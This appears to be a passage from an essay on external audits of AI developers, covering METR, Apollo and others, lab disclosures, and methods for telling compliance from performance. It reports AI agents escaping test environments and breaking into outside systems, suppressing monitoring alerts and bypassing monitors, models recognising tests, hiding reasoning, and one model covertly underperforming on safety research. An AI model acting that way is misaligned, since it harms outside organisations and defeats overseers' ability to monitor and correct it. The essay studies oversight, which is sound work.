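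The companies had no right to approve the report, which was an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements. METR was unusually frank about the concessions it did make. Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could withdraw for any reason, and METR would not disclose the withdrawal. The public therefore can't tell whether a fifth company withdrew before the report covered the other four. Companies could also redact or anonymise their own information. METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions, and it removed several interesting details without a note.

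METR also admitted that its need for good relations with the companies had affected its decisions. It was fairly reluctant to contest redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. A careful auditor would leave out many such claims anyway, but an outsider can't tell how many METR would have included if it hadn't needed the company's goodwill.

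METR's position resembles that of the good adviser in Morris's model, who shades her advice so that people will consult her again. Unlike her, METR told everyone what it was doing. One commenter on the report thought METR needed the relationship more than the companies needed the evaluation.

### The incidents of summer 2026

On 21 July OpenAI announced that its agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, examine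 its internal records, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

Anthropic similarly disclosed that Claude models had reached the open internet from cybersecurity tests that should have had no connection to it, and had then got into outside organisations' real systems. By early October METR was investigating those incidents too, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

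In August 2026 Anthropic also raised its own ratings for two of the four kinds of risk in its second risk report, though neither went above "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal site ai.rud.is. Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous content, had an eleven-month gap that the company hadn't noticed at the time. An outsider would have had little chance of discovering the gap, so this admission is better evidence of honesty than most of what developers have disclosed.

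Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could have requested an external review of the August report but hadn't, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). METR reviewed two sections of the report anyway (METR, *Updates*, 2026).

From 21 July to 11 August, OpenAI let one researcher from METR and one from Redwood look for weaknesses in the system that monitors its internal agents. They found several, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

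OpenAI received a 61-page report on the weaknesses, while the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the two researchers had agreed not to reveal what it removed. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes. The researchers saw far more of OpenAI's systems than METR saw of Anthropic's in 2025, but they could tell the public less about what their account left out.

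### The pledges of September

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. He also wanted outside evaluators to work inside the leading developers, and named METR as a suitable one. Anthropic said these evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's and could observe training, talk to staff and examine how it builds and deploys its models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the same day that OpenAI would follow Anthropic's example, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

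Later that month, the heads of six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" who would assess their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). This was a weaker promise because a developer could keep it without giving anyone the access an employee has.

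Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, is leading the work, and Anthropic will pay for it. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess.

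Accenture could lose a valuable partner if Faculty's findings were harsh enough, though Faculty may still do excellent work. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had yet settled the standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding, and was discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

### What OpenAI agreed to in November

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November and described them in a blog post. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the evaluators can see some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* compares the terms with Altman's pledge and quotes OpenAI and the evaluators at length.

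| Evaluator and developer | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | METR sets priorities within that run; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope |
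| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, then perhaps eight more in early 2027; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will publish some |
| Faculty at Anthropic | How Anthropic trains, builds and deploys models | Access comparable to an employee's, as pledged; Anthropic pays |
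| METR at Anthropic | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | 11 weeks; Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and METR could say that it had |

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but can't remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. OpenAI can also withhold some information from Apollo for security, technical or intellectual property reasons, according to *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*, on the Russian technology site the-geek.ru.

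Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might mention that her team switched off a monitor for two weeks. If Apollo finds the gap in the logs, it can publish the finding. If it can't and OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined an attestation and explain how this limits its conclusions.

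The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, since an engineer can be mistaken. It also makes a refusal visible, so staying silent has some downside for OpenAI. But the public won't know whether OpenAI refused to confirm something trivial or something serious, and may not infer much from the refusal.

The evaluators still have much less access than an employee would. Mowshowitz points out that they can't read OpenAI's internal messages on Slack, that OpenAI limits whom they can talk to, and that the engagements are short. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope agreed for its project is "less expansive". Mowshowitz also notes that none of the four projects will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is probably the largest omission for an auditor interested in compliance.

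OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House accord, and Mowshowitz accepts that they plausibly satisfy it. He is concerned that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge, and he hopes the pilot will lead to something closer to it. OpenAI called the pilot a first phase and said nobody has yet standardised such assessments.

Developers also have honest reasons to give reviewers limited access at first. They worry that an evaluator's staff could take secrets to a rival. The evaluator METR disclosed two security incidents in August, including the theft of a key to public AI models, though it believed the attackers had reached nothing sensitive. A company sincere about openness might therefore start with narrow pilots, but it would then have to widen them.

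### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

METR's most important finding so far concerns the possibility it said Anthropic had overlooked in the February report. From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. On 5 November, it reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

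According to a list quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's evidence included scores for unreleased models, historical figures on the efficiency of Anthropic's training methods, internal surveys, figures for spending on AI agents, and about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic set some topics off limits in the interviews, and in a few cases it withheld relevant information it considered too sensitive.

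The main public evidence is Anthropic's index, which combines its models' scores on many standard tests into one number. Since October 2025, the index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training didn't explain the change. It estimated that using AI caused about 80% of the acceleration but considered this figure very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

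Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates. In informal polls, users of its best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and one person's productivity isn't the same as the company's progress.

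Mowshowitz reports that in September Anthropic had estimated the acceleration to be at least 1.5, in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the technical report that accompanies the model). This lower figure was a minimum, so it doesn't contradict a best estimate of 1.9.

In the card for another model, Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic reported an acceleration of 1.7, and METR explained that its own figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. If the September estimate used the same index, Anthropic and METR were measuring the same kind of thing, but METR had later and more complete data.

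The result depends heavily on the unreleased models. Mowshowitz thinks that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic made one large jump and otherwise kept to its old pace. Including the internal models rules out that argument. Figures based on released models can be accurate but incomplete, as can a declaration to the IAEA.

According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic wrote in its August risk report that AI assistance made its research significantly faster, but that it didn't yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. This doesn't necessarily conflict with METR's finding, because METR compared the present with the past, not research with AI to research without it.

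Suppose Anthropic used to make one unit of progress a month and now makes two, and that AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without that help it would now make 1.2 units, so AI makes its progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2). The company could therefore have doubled its old pace even though AI was less than doubling its speed. The true figure would be somewhat higher, because Anthropic was already using some AI before October 2025.

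The difference in definitions doesn't fully excuse the August report. METR read the public and private versions, along with other internal data, and judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR could make this adverse finding about a safety document only because Anthropic had shown it the private version.

METR's result isn't fully independent of Anthropic either. Anthropic designed the index and supplied the scores for the unreleased models, so METR's agreement about the direction of the trend rests partly on Anthropic's own work. METR did see sample test questions and answers, which would have made crude fabrication risky. METR also warned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

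### Why Anthropic hid most of the evidence

METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material, but it acknowledged that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, said details were redacted because they were commercially sensitive and because publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and promised that Anthropic would publish its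 own analysis, including where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

McCandlish's reasons are believable. A developer with a real method for speeding up research would want to keep it secret whether or not it was honest about safety, so the redactions are weak evidence either way. The redactions also didn't prevent METR from publishing an awkward conclusion less than two months after Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to slow down.

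It is harder to say how much that conclusion hurt Anthropic. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month, in what could be the largest such sale ever. News that its models were improving twice as fast might alarm regulators but also attract investors. Because this admission could help the company, it is less persuasive evidence of real compliance than the one about the eleven-month gap, which was only embarrassing.

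In October 2025, METR judged Anthropic's redactions small and justified. A year later, METR had seen far more internal information, but the public could check a much smaller share of what METR relied on. Both changes could easily have the same cause, since the most useful internal data is often also the most valuable to a competitor. Anyone judging whether Anthropic has become more open therefore needs to consider what it shows its auditor separately from what it lets the auditor publish.

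### Two readings of the record

On a favourable reading, the developers have become more open because at least some of the people running them want outside scrutiny. Outside pressure can't explain all of it. Anthropic invited METR to review its risk report nine months before the Hugging Face attack, and all four companies in the Frontier Risk Report took part before the attack. McCandlish says work on the acceleration study began earlier in the year. The developers have let METR publish criticism and changed their documents in response.

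On a less favourable reading, the developers have given outsiders access that is useful to the developers themselves. When METR finds a hole in a monitoring system, the company gets free security advice, which it would want whether or not it meant to keep its safety commitments. Reviews of those commitments would burden the companies more, and they are rare. The companies also made their most ambitious promises while under pressure from politicians and the public, and OpenAI's contract committed it to less than it had originally promised.

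Most of the evidence fits both real compliance and strategic performance, and each may apply to Anthropic and OpenAI to different degrees. Anthropic has the longer record of showing METR documents that turned out to contain mistakes. OpenAI gave outsiders its internal records after a serious attack and then allowed them to publish an unflattering account, which it could have tried to avoid. But some of its safety staff came to doubt that it would remain open.

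### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR for the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

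Balesni said OpenAI had told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied. In an open letter, the three urged OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators and warned that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak.

OpenAI replied on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. The company denied firing anyone for raising safety concerns and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. The Financial Express article *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints the full statement. OpenAI gave no specifics, saying it generally keeps employment matters private. This is normal for an employer, but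 it leaves outsiders unable to judge who is right.

Korbak and Balesni both feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. Five weeks later OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR, so the strongest form of that fear was wrong. But the November terms support Balesni's recollection that, in his last week at the company, outside auditors were negotiating for small improvements in access that "sounded not even close" to what Altman had pledged.

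Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they probably make an evaluator's work harder. An engineer at OpenAI now knows that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute over what they had shared with outsiders. She may answer only the questions that Apollo asks, and check with a lawyer first. Apollo would get polite and punctual answers but fewer of the unprompted remarks that help an auditor decide where to look. OpenAI could reduce the damage by giving staff clear written rules on what they can tell evaluators.

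### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, the same day OpenAI signed the agreements with its four evaluators. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the company misled the public about its safety practices and knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. He called the Hugging Face attack the predictable result of a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI's spokesman replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major developer has identified.

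OpenAI was already finalising the agreements in early October, so they weren't a response to the lawsuit. But the attorney general's office served the company with an investigative subpoena that month, which means OpenAI knew it was under investigation when it signed.

Some of California's evidence came from OpenAI. Bonta describes the attack as one of 80 known incidents. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These aren't 80 confirmed attacks on other companies, and the number partly reflects how thoroughly OpenAI searched, because investigators tend to find more when they have more access. The complaint also cites OpenAI's public disclosure that internal agents had been able to suppress monitoring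 alerts, and its later research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

Other developers may conclude from this that it is safer not to look for such incidents, or not to write them down. As with Iraq, a party that expects every admission to count against it has less reason to make any. But California can hardly ignore an attack on another company just because the attacker's developer was candid afterwards. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's lack of transparency has hidden the true extent of its violations.

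A court could ease the conflict by treating OpenAI more leniently for incidents it reported than for any it hid. California wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation it proves, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and orders to change how OpenAI operates. No court has yet ruled on any of the claims. If the case goes ahead, California can ask a judge to make OpenAI produce internal documents, and the state's lawyers may then see evidence that the company never offered to an evaluator.

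## Separating compliance from performance in an audit of an AI developer

An evaluator, unlike a court, usually has to negotiate for access, so it needs tests that a developer can't pass just by being helpful.

Suppose a developer has promised to monitor every AI agent that can change its training code, and to have a person review every serious alert within 48 hours. The developer is far more cooperative at its fourth audit than at its first, and the auditor wants to know whether it is keeping the promise.

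### Recording the commitment first

Before the audit begins, the auditor and the developer should agree on a dated copy of the promise. It must define a "serious alert" and state what result would count as a failure. Brundage and colleagues recommend this kind of pre-registration, which they borrow from the sciences, because it stops people from fitting their criteria to results they have already seen.

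A developer that is performing compliance may change the definition of a serious alert after the auditor has read the logs. For example, once the auditor has found 30 late reviews, the developer may decide that 25 of the alerts were never serious. A developer that is really complying has little reason to do this. One that has only learned to prepare will do well on whatever the document lists, but no better than before on anything else.

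This won't help much if the promise is vague or too easy. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) argues that neither California's law nor the EU's code of practice defines loss of control precisely enough to guide consistent oversight. A developer could promise to report every loss of control and then decide, case by case, what counts as one.

The auditor also shouldn't tell the developer more than the standard itself. If the developer knows which logs the auditor will read, it can tidy those logs. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to widen an audit once it has begun, since some problems only become apparent then.

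### Letting the auditor choose the sample

Developers run many models, including unfinished versions, versions for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for auditing the most visible or best-behaved system and treating it as typical. To avoid this, the auditor needs a full list of the systems in use and a staff directory, and should choose from both without the developer's help.

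Suppose the developer has 50 internal systems and has left five unmonitored. If the developer picks ten for the auditor to examine, it can avoid those five. If the auditor picks ten at random, the sample has a 69% chance of including at least one of them.

If a developer is complying, ten systems chosen at random should look much like the ten it would have chosen itself. If it complies only where someone is watching, its public model will probably be in order, but some of its internal tools won't be. If it is divided internally, some teams will do well and others badly.

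An engineer on duty when the alerts came in will usually know more about late reviews than the head of safety. The auditor should also pick several such engineers and interview them without a manager or lawyer in the room, which Blix's inspectors could rarely arrange in Iraq. Even in private, engineers may be careful about what they say, given the dismissals at OpenAI.

### Asking at short notice

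Suppose the auditor asks one morning for every serious alert from the previous Tuesday, with the time a person first opened each one, and wants the answer that afternoon. A developer that is complying might send an untidy but complete answer, while one that is putting on a performance is more likely to ask for a meeting about the scope of the request. A developer that has only learned to prepare for audits may send a late and badly organised answer even though its staff reviewed every alert on time.

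Surprise inspections are less useful at an AI developer than in a factory, because an engineer can switch on a monitor in minutes. The auditor should therefore ask for last week's records rather than today's. An honest developer may be slow to provide them because its security team has to approve each transfer of data. The auditor can allow for this by finding out how long the developer's own staff wait for the same records.

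Many evaluations of AI models have been more like scheduled visits, with the developer handing over a nearly finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion, since it was trying to become an embedded evaluator at the time, but its point about timing is correct.

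### Comparing the account with logs, chips and staff

A developer's computer records are harder to stage than an interview. Auditors can use compute accounting, which tracks how a developer uses its computing power, to check that it has described its activities fully. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, which could run for 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Its records show 61 million chip-hours of declared work and 5 million of idle time. The remaining 6 million could be a bookkeeping error or an undisclosed training run.

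Unexplained hours in a developer's compute records resemble the gap in South Africa's uranium records. If the developer is complying, the number of unexplained hours should fall as the auditor asks for more detail. A developer that is only performing cooperation will struggle to account for them without inventing a project. But the auditor won't notice a secret run small enough to pass for measurement error, or one on chips rented under another name. Brundage and colleagues say that compute accounting is technically hard, and that auditors doing less intensive audits will probably have to take the developer's figures on trust.

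Logs have a further weakness in this industry because AI systems, as well as the developer, might alter them. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems could cover up their own misbehaviour, and said developers should protect their monitoring tools as carefully as critical security systems. If an hour is missing from the log, an auditor may not be able to tell whether an engineer deleted it, an AI agent did, or the software crashed.

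Staff can report things that never reach a log. They need a confidential channel and protection from retaliation, and Brundage and colleagues also suggest paying bounties for some reports. If a developer is complying, managers will usually know about the problems that staff report and will have begun to fix them. If it is only performing compliance, the reports will contradict the official account, or staff will be too afraid to make any, so an absence of reports is hard to interpret.

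Reports can also be too general to settle whether the developer broke a particular rule. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in autumn 2026 and said that the companies building this technology weren't being nearly careful enough. thezvi quotes his explanation in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, and it concerns culture more than specific rules. Because Robinson knew how OpenAI put its safety reports together, his explanation is a good reason to check those reports closely, but an auditor can't use it to determine whether OpenAI reviewed its alerts on time.

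### Estimating how many incidents are missing

An auditor can check whether a developer's list of incidents is complete by using capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark some fish, release them, and count how many marked fish turn up in the next catch. The two inspection teams at the chemical plant were using a version of this method.

In an illustrative case, the developer discloses 40 incidents in which agents broke its rules. The auditor independently finds 20, and 10 incidents are on both lists. The estimate is

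estimated total = (40 × 20) ÷ 10 = 80.

The developer had disclosed half of the incidents that the auditor found, so it has probably disclosed about half of all incidents. Together, the developer's and auditor's lists contain 50 different incidents, which leaves about 30 that are on neither list and makes the total about 80. This estimate is rough because the numbers are small, and the 95% range for the total is about 50 to 100.

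Now suppose the developer discloses mainly the incidents it expects the auditor to find. The overlap rises from 10 to 18, and the estimated total falls to 44. The two lists contain 42 different incidents, so only about two appear to be missing. The developer therefore looks almost completely open, although it has become more selective and the true total could still be 80.

The auditor can partly correct for this by dividing the incidents into groups. Suppose 22 of the developer's incidents and 18 of the auditor's affected outside companies, and 17 of these are on both lists. The estimated total for this group is about 23. The developer's other 18 incidents and the auditor's other 2 were purely internal, with one on both lists, which gives an estimate of 36. The combined estimate rises from 44 to 59. The figure of 36 depends on a single match, so the auditor would do better to treat it as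 a reason to search harder inside the company than as a count.

Both lists also have to use the same definition of an incident. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six cases of "unexpected or concerning behavior" by its models. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026), citing Axios, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models had bypassed monitors and other restrictions. The larger figure came from unnamed sources and covered two companies, and most of the cases weren't known to have done tangible harm, so the difference doesn't show that OpenAI was hiding thousands of serious incidents.

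The auditor's list can't come from the developer's own publications, either. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public sources, 21 from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. If an auditor compared those 21 with what Anthropic had disclosed, they would all match, but only because they came from those disclosures. METR's list also doesn't show that Anthropic's models behave worse than OpenAI's, since Anthropic may have published more.

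In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had got into other organisations' systems, but this disclosure was incomplete. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff noticed the omission in August while assembling material for METR.

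Anthropic published its mistake, which suggests carelessness more than concealment. But METR was about to receive the transcripts and might have found the incident anyway, which weakens the admission as evidence of honesty.

Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but finding the four again is only a modest test of the search, because its designers already knew what the four looked like, and a search that catches half of such incidents would still catch all four about 6% of the time. An outside auditor could learn more by secretly adding 20 realistic fake incidents to the transcripts and counting how many the search flags.

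Random sampling is no substitute when incidents are this rare. If each of the four incidents occupied one transcript, an auditor would have to read about 210 million of the 481 million transcripts for a 90% chance of finding at least one, according to the IAEA's sampling formula. Sampling works much better for common failures. If none of 300 randomly sampled alerts was reviewed late, the auditor can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all alerts were reviewed late.

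### Acts that cost the developer something

A delayed release can be a costly signal. Suppose tests show that a new model can disable the developer's monitoring. Delaying the release by a month would cost the developer $300 million in revenue but earn it a reputation for caution worth $100 million. A developer that only wants to look safe will release the model. One that also values avoiding the danger at $400 million will wait. But if legislators are about to vote on strict new rules, that reputation might be worth $500 million, and both developers will wait.

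To interpret a delay, the auditor needs to know the planned release date and the reasons staff gave at the time, since developers also postpone releases when a model isn't good enough or they are short of chips. A delay is more convincing evidence of compliance if the developer names the test the model failed and lets an outsider confirm the repair before release. A lack of delays doesn't count against a developer whose models have passed their tests.

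A developer can also postpone the public release but keep using the model internally. Apollo argues that some of the most severe risks may arise during internal use, for instance if a model tampers with its successor. The auditor should therefore also check whether the developer restricted its own use of the model.

### A public account of refusals and redactions

The auditor should keep a list of everything it asked for, what it received, and the reason for each refusal, and should publish as much of this as it can. Complying developers will refuse some requests too, but their refusals should depend on how sensitive the material is. A developer that is performing will tend to refuse when the evidence would count against it.

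Suppose a draft report contains 40 passages that support the developer's safety claim and 20 that count against it. The developer removes 10 of the supporting passages (25%) and 15 of the damaging ones (75%). This looks like an attempt to hide damaging evidence, but the damaging passages may also contain more trade secrets. The auditor could ask an expert who doesn't know the report's conclusions to rate how sensitive each passage is. If the damaging passages are no more sensitive than the rest, the developer needs to explain why it removed a much larger share of them.

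Under existing rules, financial auditors can qualify their opinion or decline to give one if a company withholds evidence they need. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw similar adverse inferences when a developer refuses access without adequate justification, with an independent process for settling disputes.

Even when a developer redacts nothing from a review, its cooperation can be hard to interpret. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the three METR researchers didn't change any of their conclusions. Readers still can't know whether the researchers would have written a harsher review without the veto. Under its newer terms with METR, Anthropic has no veto and can redact only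 certain kinds of information, and METR may say whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

A published list of refusals also can't include documents the auditor never knew about. It works best alongside compute accounting and staff reports, which can suggest what else to ask for.

### Looking again after attention has moved on

Public interest in AI incidents fades, and embedded evaluators leave when their contracts end, so an auditor should return some months later and repeat a few of the same measurements. METR tentatively planned to repeat its four-company Frontier Risk Report in late 2026.

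This test works better at an AI developer than in a Maricopa kitchen, because digital records let the auditor look back at the months when nobody was watching. Suppose staff reviewed 95% of serious alerts on time while evaluators were in the building, and 60% in the three months after they left. The developer was probably trying harder for the evaluators, much as American counties had cleaner air on monitoring days. If the figure stays near 95%, the improvement is probably real. If the developer had only become better at preparing, its answers would be slower and its files messier after the evaluators left, but staff would review alerts as quickly as before.

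The comparison is less clear if the developer has introduced a new model in the meantime. A more capable model may set off more alerts, and the same staff may fall behind even if they are as conscientious as before. The developer must also agree in advance to keep the logs, since it could otherwise delete them under an ordinary retention policy. A developer that knows someone will read the logs later is still being watched to some extent, but that gives it a good reason to keep reviewing alerts.

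### When the model may be performing too

A complying developer can still give an auditor misleading test results, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. If a new model misbehaves less often in tests than the old one, it may be better behaved, or it may just be better at recognising tests. Its training may also have removed the visible signs of misbehaviour without removing the cause.

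OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes an experiment by Apollo that shows why compliance is hard to separate from performance. Apollo gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reasons to believe that high scores might block its release or lead OpenAI to remove some of its abilities. The model still answered almost every question correctly, so it didn't seem to be underperforming on purpose. But in 52% of these samples, and none of the comparison samples, its reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test. The good scores are therefore weaker evidence of what GPT-5.5 would do if it thought the consequences were real.

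Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model look better. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports on models that often engage in "metagaming", which broadly means reasoning about how someone will evaluate them. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which surprised the researchers. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still useful for comparing models. OpenAI notes that a test that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look obviously artificial to the next.

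Developers and auditors often look for bad intentions in a model's chain of thought. If training rewards a model for reasoning that looks good, the model may stop planning to cheat, or it may just stop writing the plan down. Anthropic acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that its models' chain of thought had been under this sort of grading pressure, and thezvi summarised the extent as "quite a lot".

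Suppose monitors flag 100 cases of misbehaviour per million tasks before some new training, and 30 afterwards. If the monitors catch half of all cases both times, the true number has fallen from 200 to 60. If the training also made misbehaviour harder to see, so that the monitors now catch only 15%, the true number is still 200.

OpenAI found a possible example in GPT-6 Astra. It gave the model matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as work on making AI more capable. Astra met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria on the safety versions and 16% on the others. In most of the sessions where researchers first noticed the problem, Astra's chain of thought contained no obvious decision to do badly, and the monitors didn't flag anything.

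*GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, quotes Marcus Williams, who said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He thought the model might find the safety tasks suspicious and not want to refuse openly. He also warned that misalignment might become harder to detect as developers reduce its visible forms.

An auditor can look for evidence that separates the possibilities:

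- If the model is better behaved, it should also improve in ordinary use and in tests of a new design.
- If it recognises tests, it should behave differently in tests that it suspects and tests that it doesn't.
- If training has removed the signs, its written reasoning will look cleaner while the results, such as deleted files or invented figures, hardly improve.

Records of ordinary use avoid much of the problem of test recognition. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real transcripts from a public collection of coding agent sessions for misbehaviour. Such studies can show whether misbehaviour is becoming more or less common. They miss misbehaviour that leaves no sign in a transcript, and ordinary coding may be a poor guide to how a model behaves with access to a developer's own systems.

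METR's proposal for internal incidents goes further, because it would let outsiders examine the training. Developers would log incidents systematically, and independent researchers would investigate the most serious ones or at least review the investigation in depth. The researchers would ask what the model was trying to do, whether it deceived people or worked with other copies of itself, and whether particular training had encouraged this behavior. METR also wants them to assess whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment.

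According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the researchers would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. Ideally they would also train a model without part of that data to see whether the behaviour disappears. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests first publishing the basic facts from a narrower investigation.

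The auditor should judge the developer's honesty separately from the model's. OpenAI published the Astra result itself, which is modest evidence that the company is being open, even though the result is worrying evidence about the model.

### How much an audit can establish

An auditor's access determines which of these tests it can use. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels and set out what an auditor would see, and still miss, at each.

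| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could detect | What the auditor would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; tests of one system and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| 2: moderate | Months; samples of logs, compute records, and interviews across the company | Negligence; selective reporting of favourable results; broken policies in the areas examined | Problems in other areas; long-running concealment; secret training runs |
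| 3: high | Several years; full access to models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4: very high | Continuous; unannounced inspections, tamper-evident logs and checks on hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

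At the second level, auditors assume that the developer isn't deceiving them. This is reasonable when they are looking for careless mistakes, but it leaves them mostly unable to tell whether the developer's cooperation is a performance. A developer that passes such an audit has probably not been negligent in the areas the auditors examined, but it could still be hiding something elsewhere.

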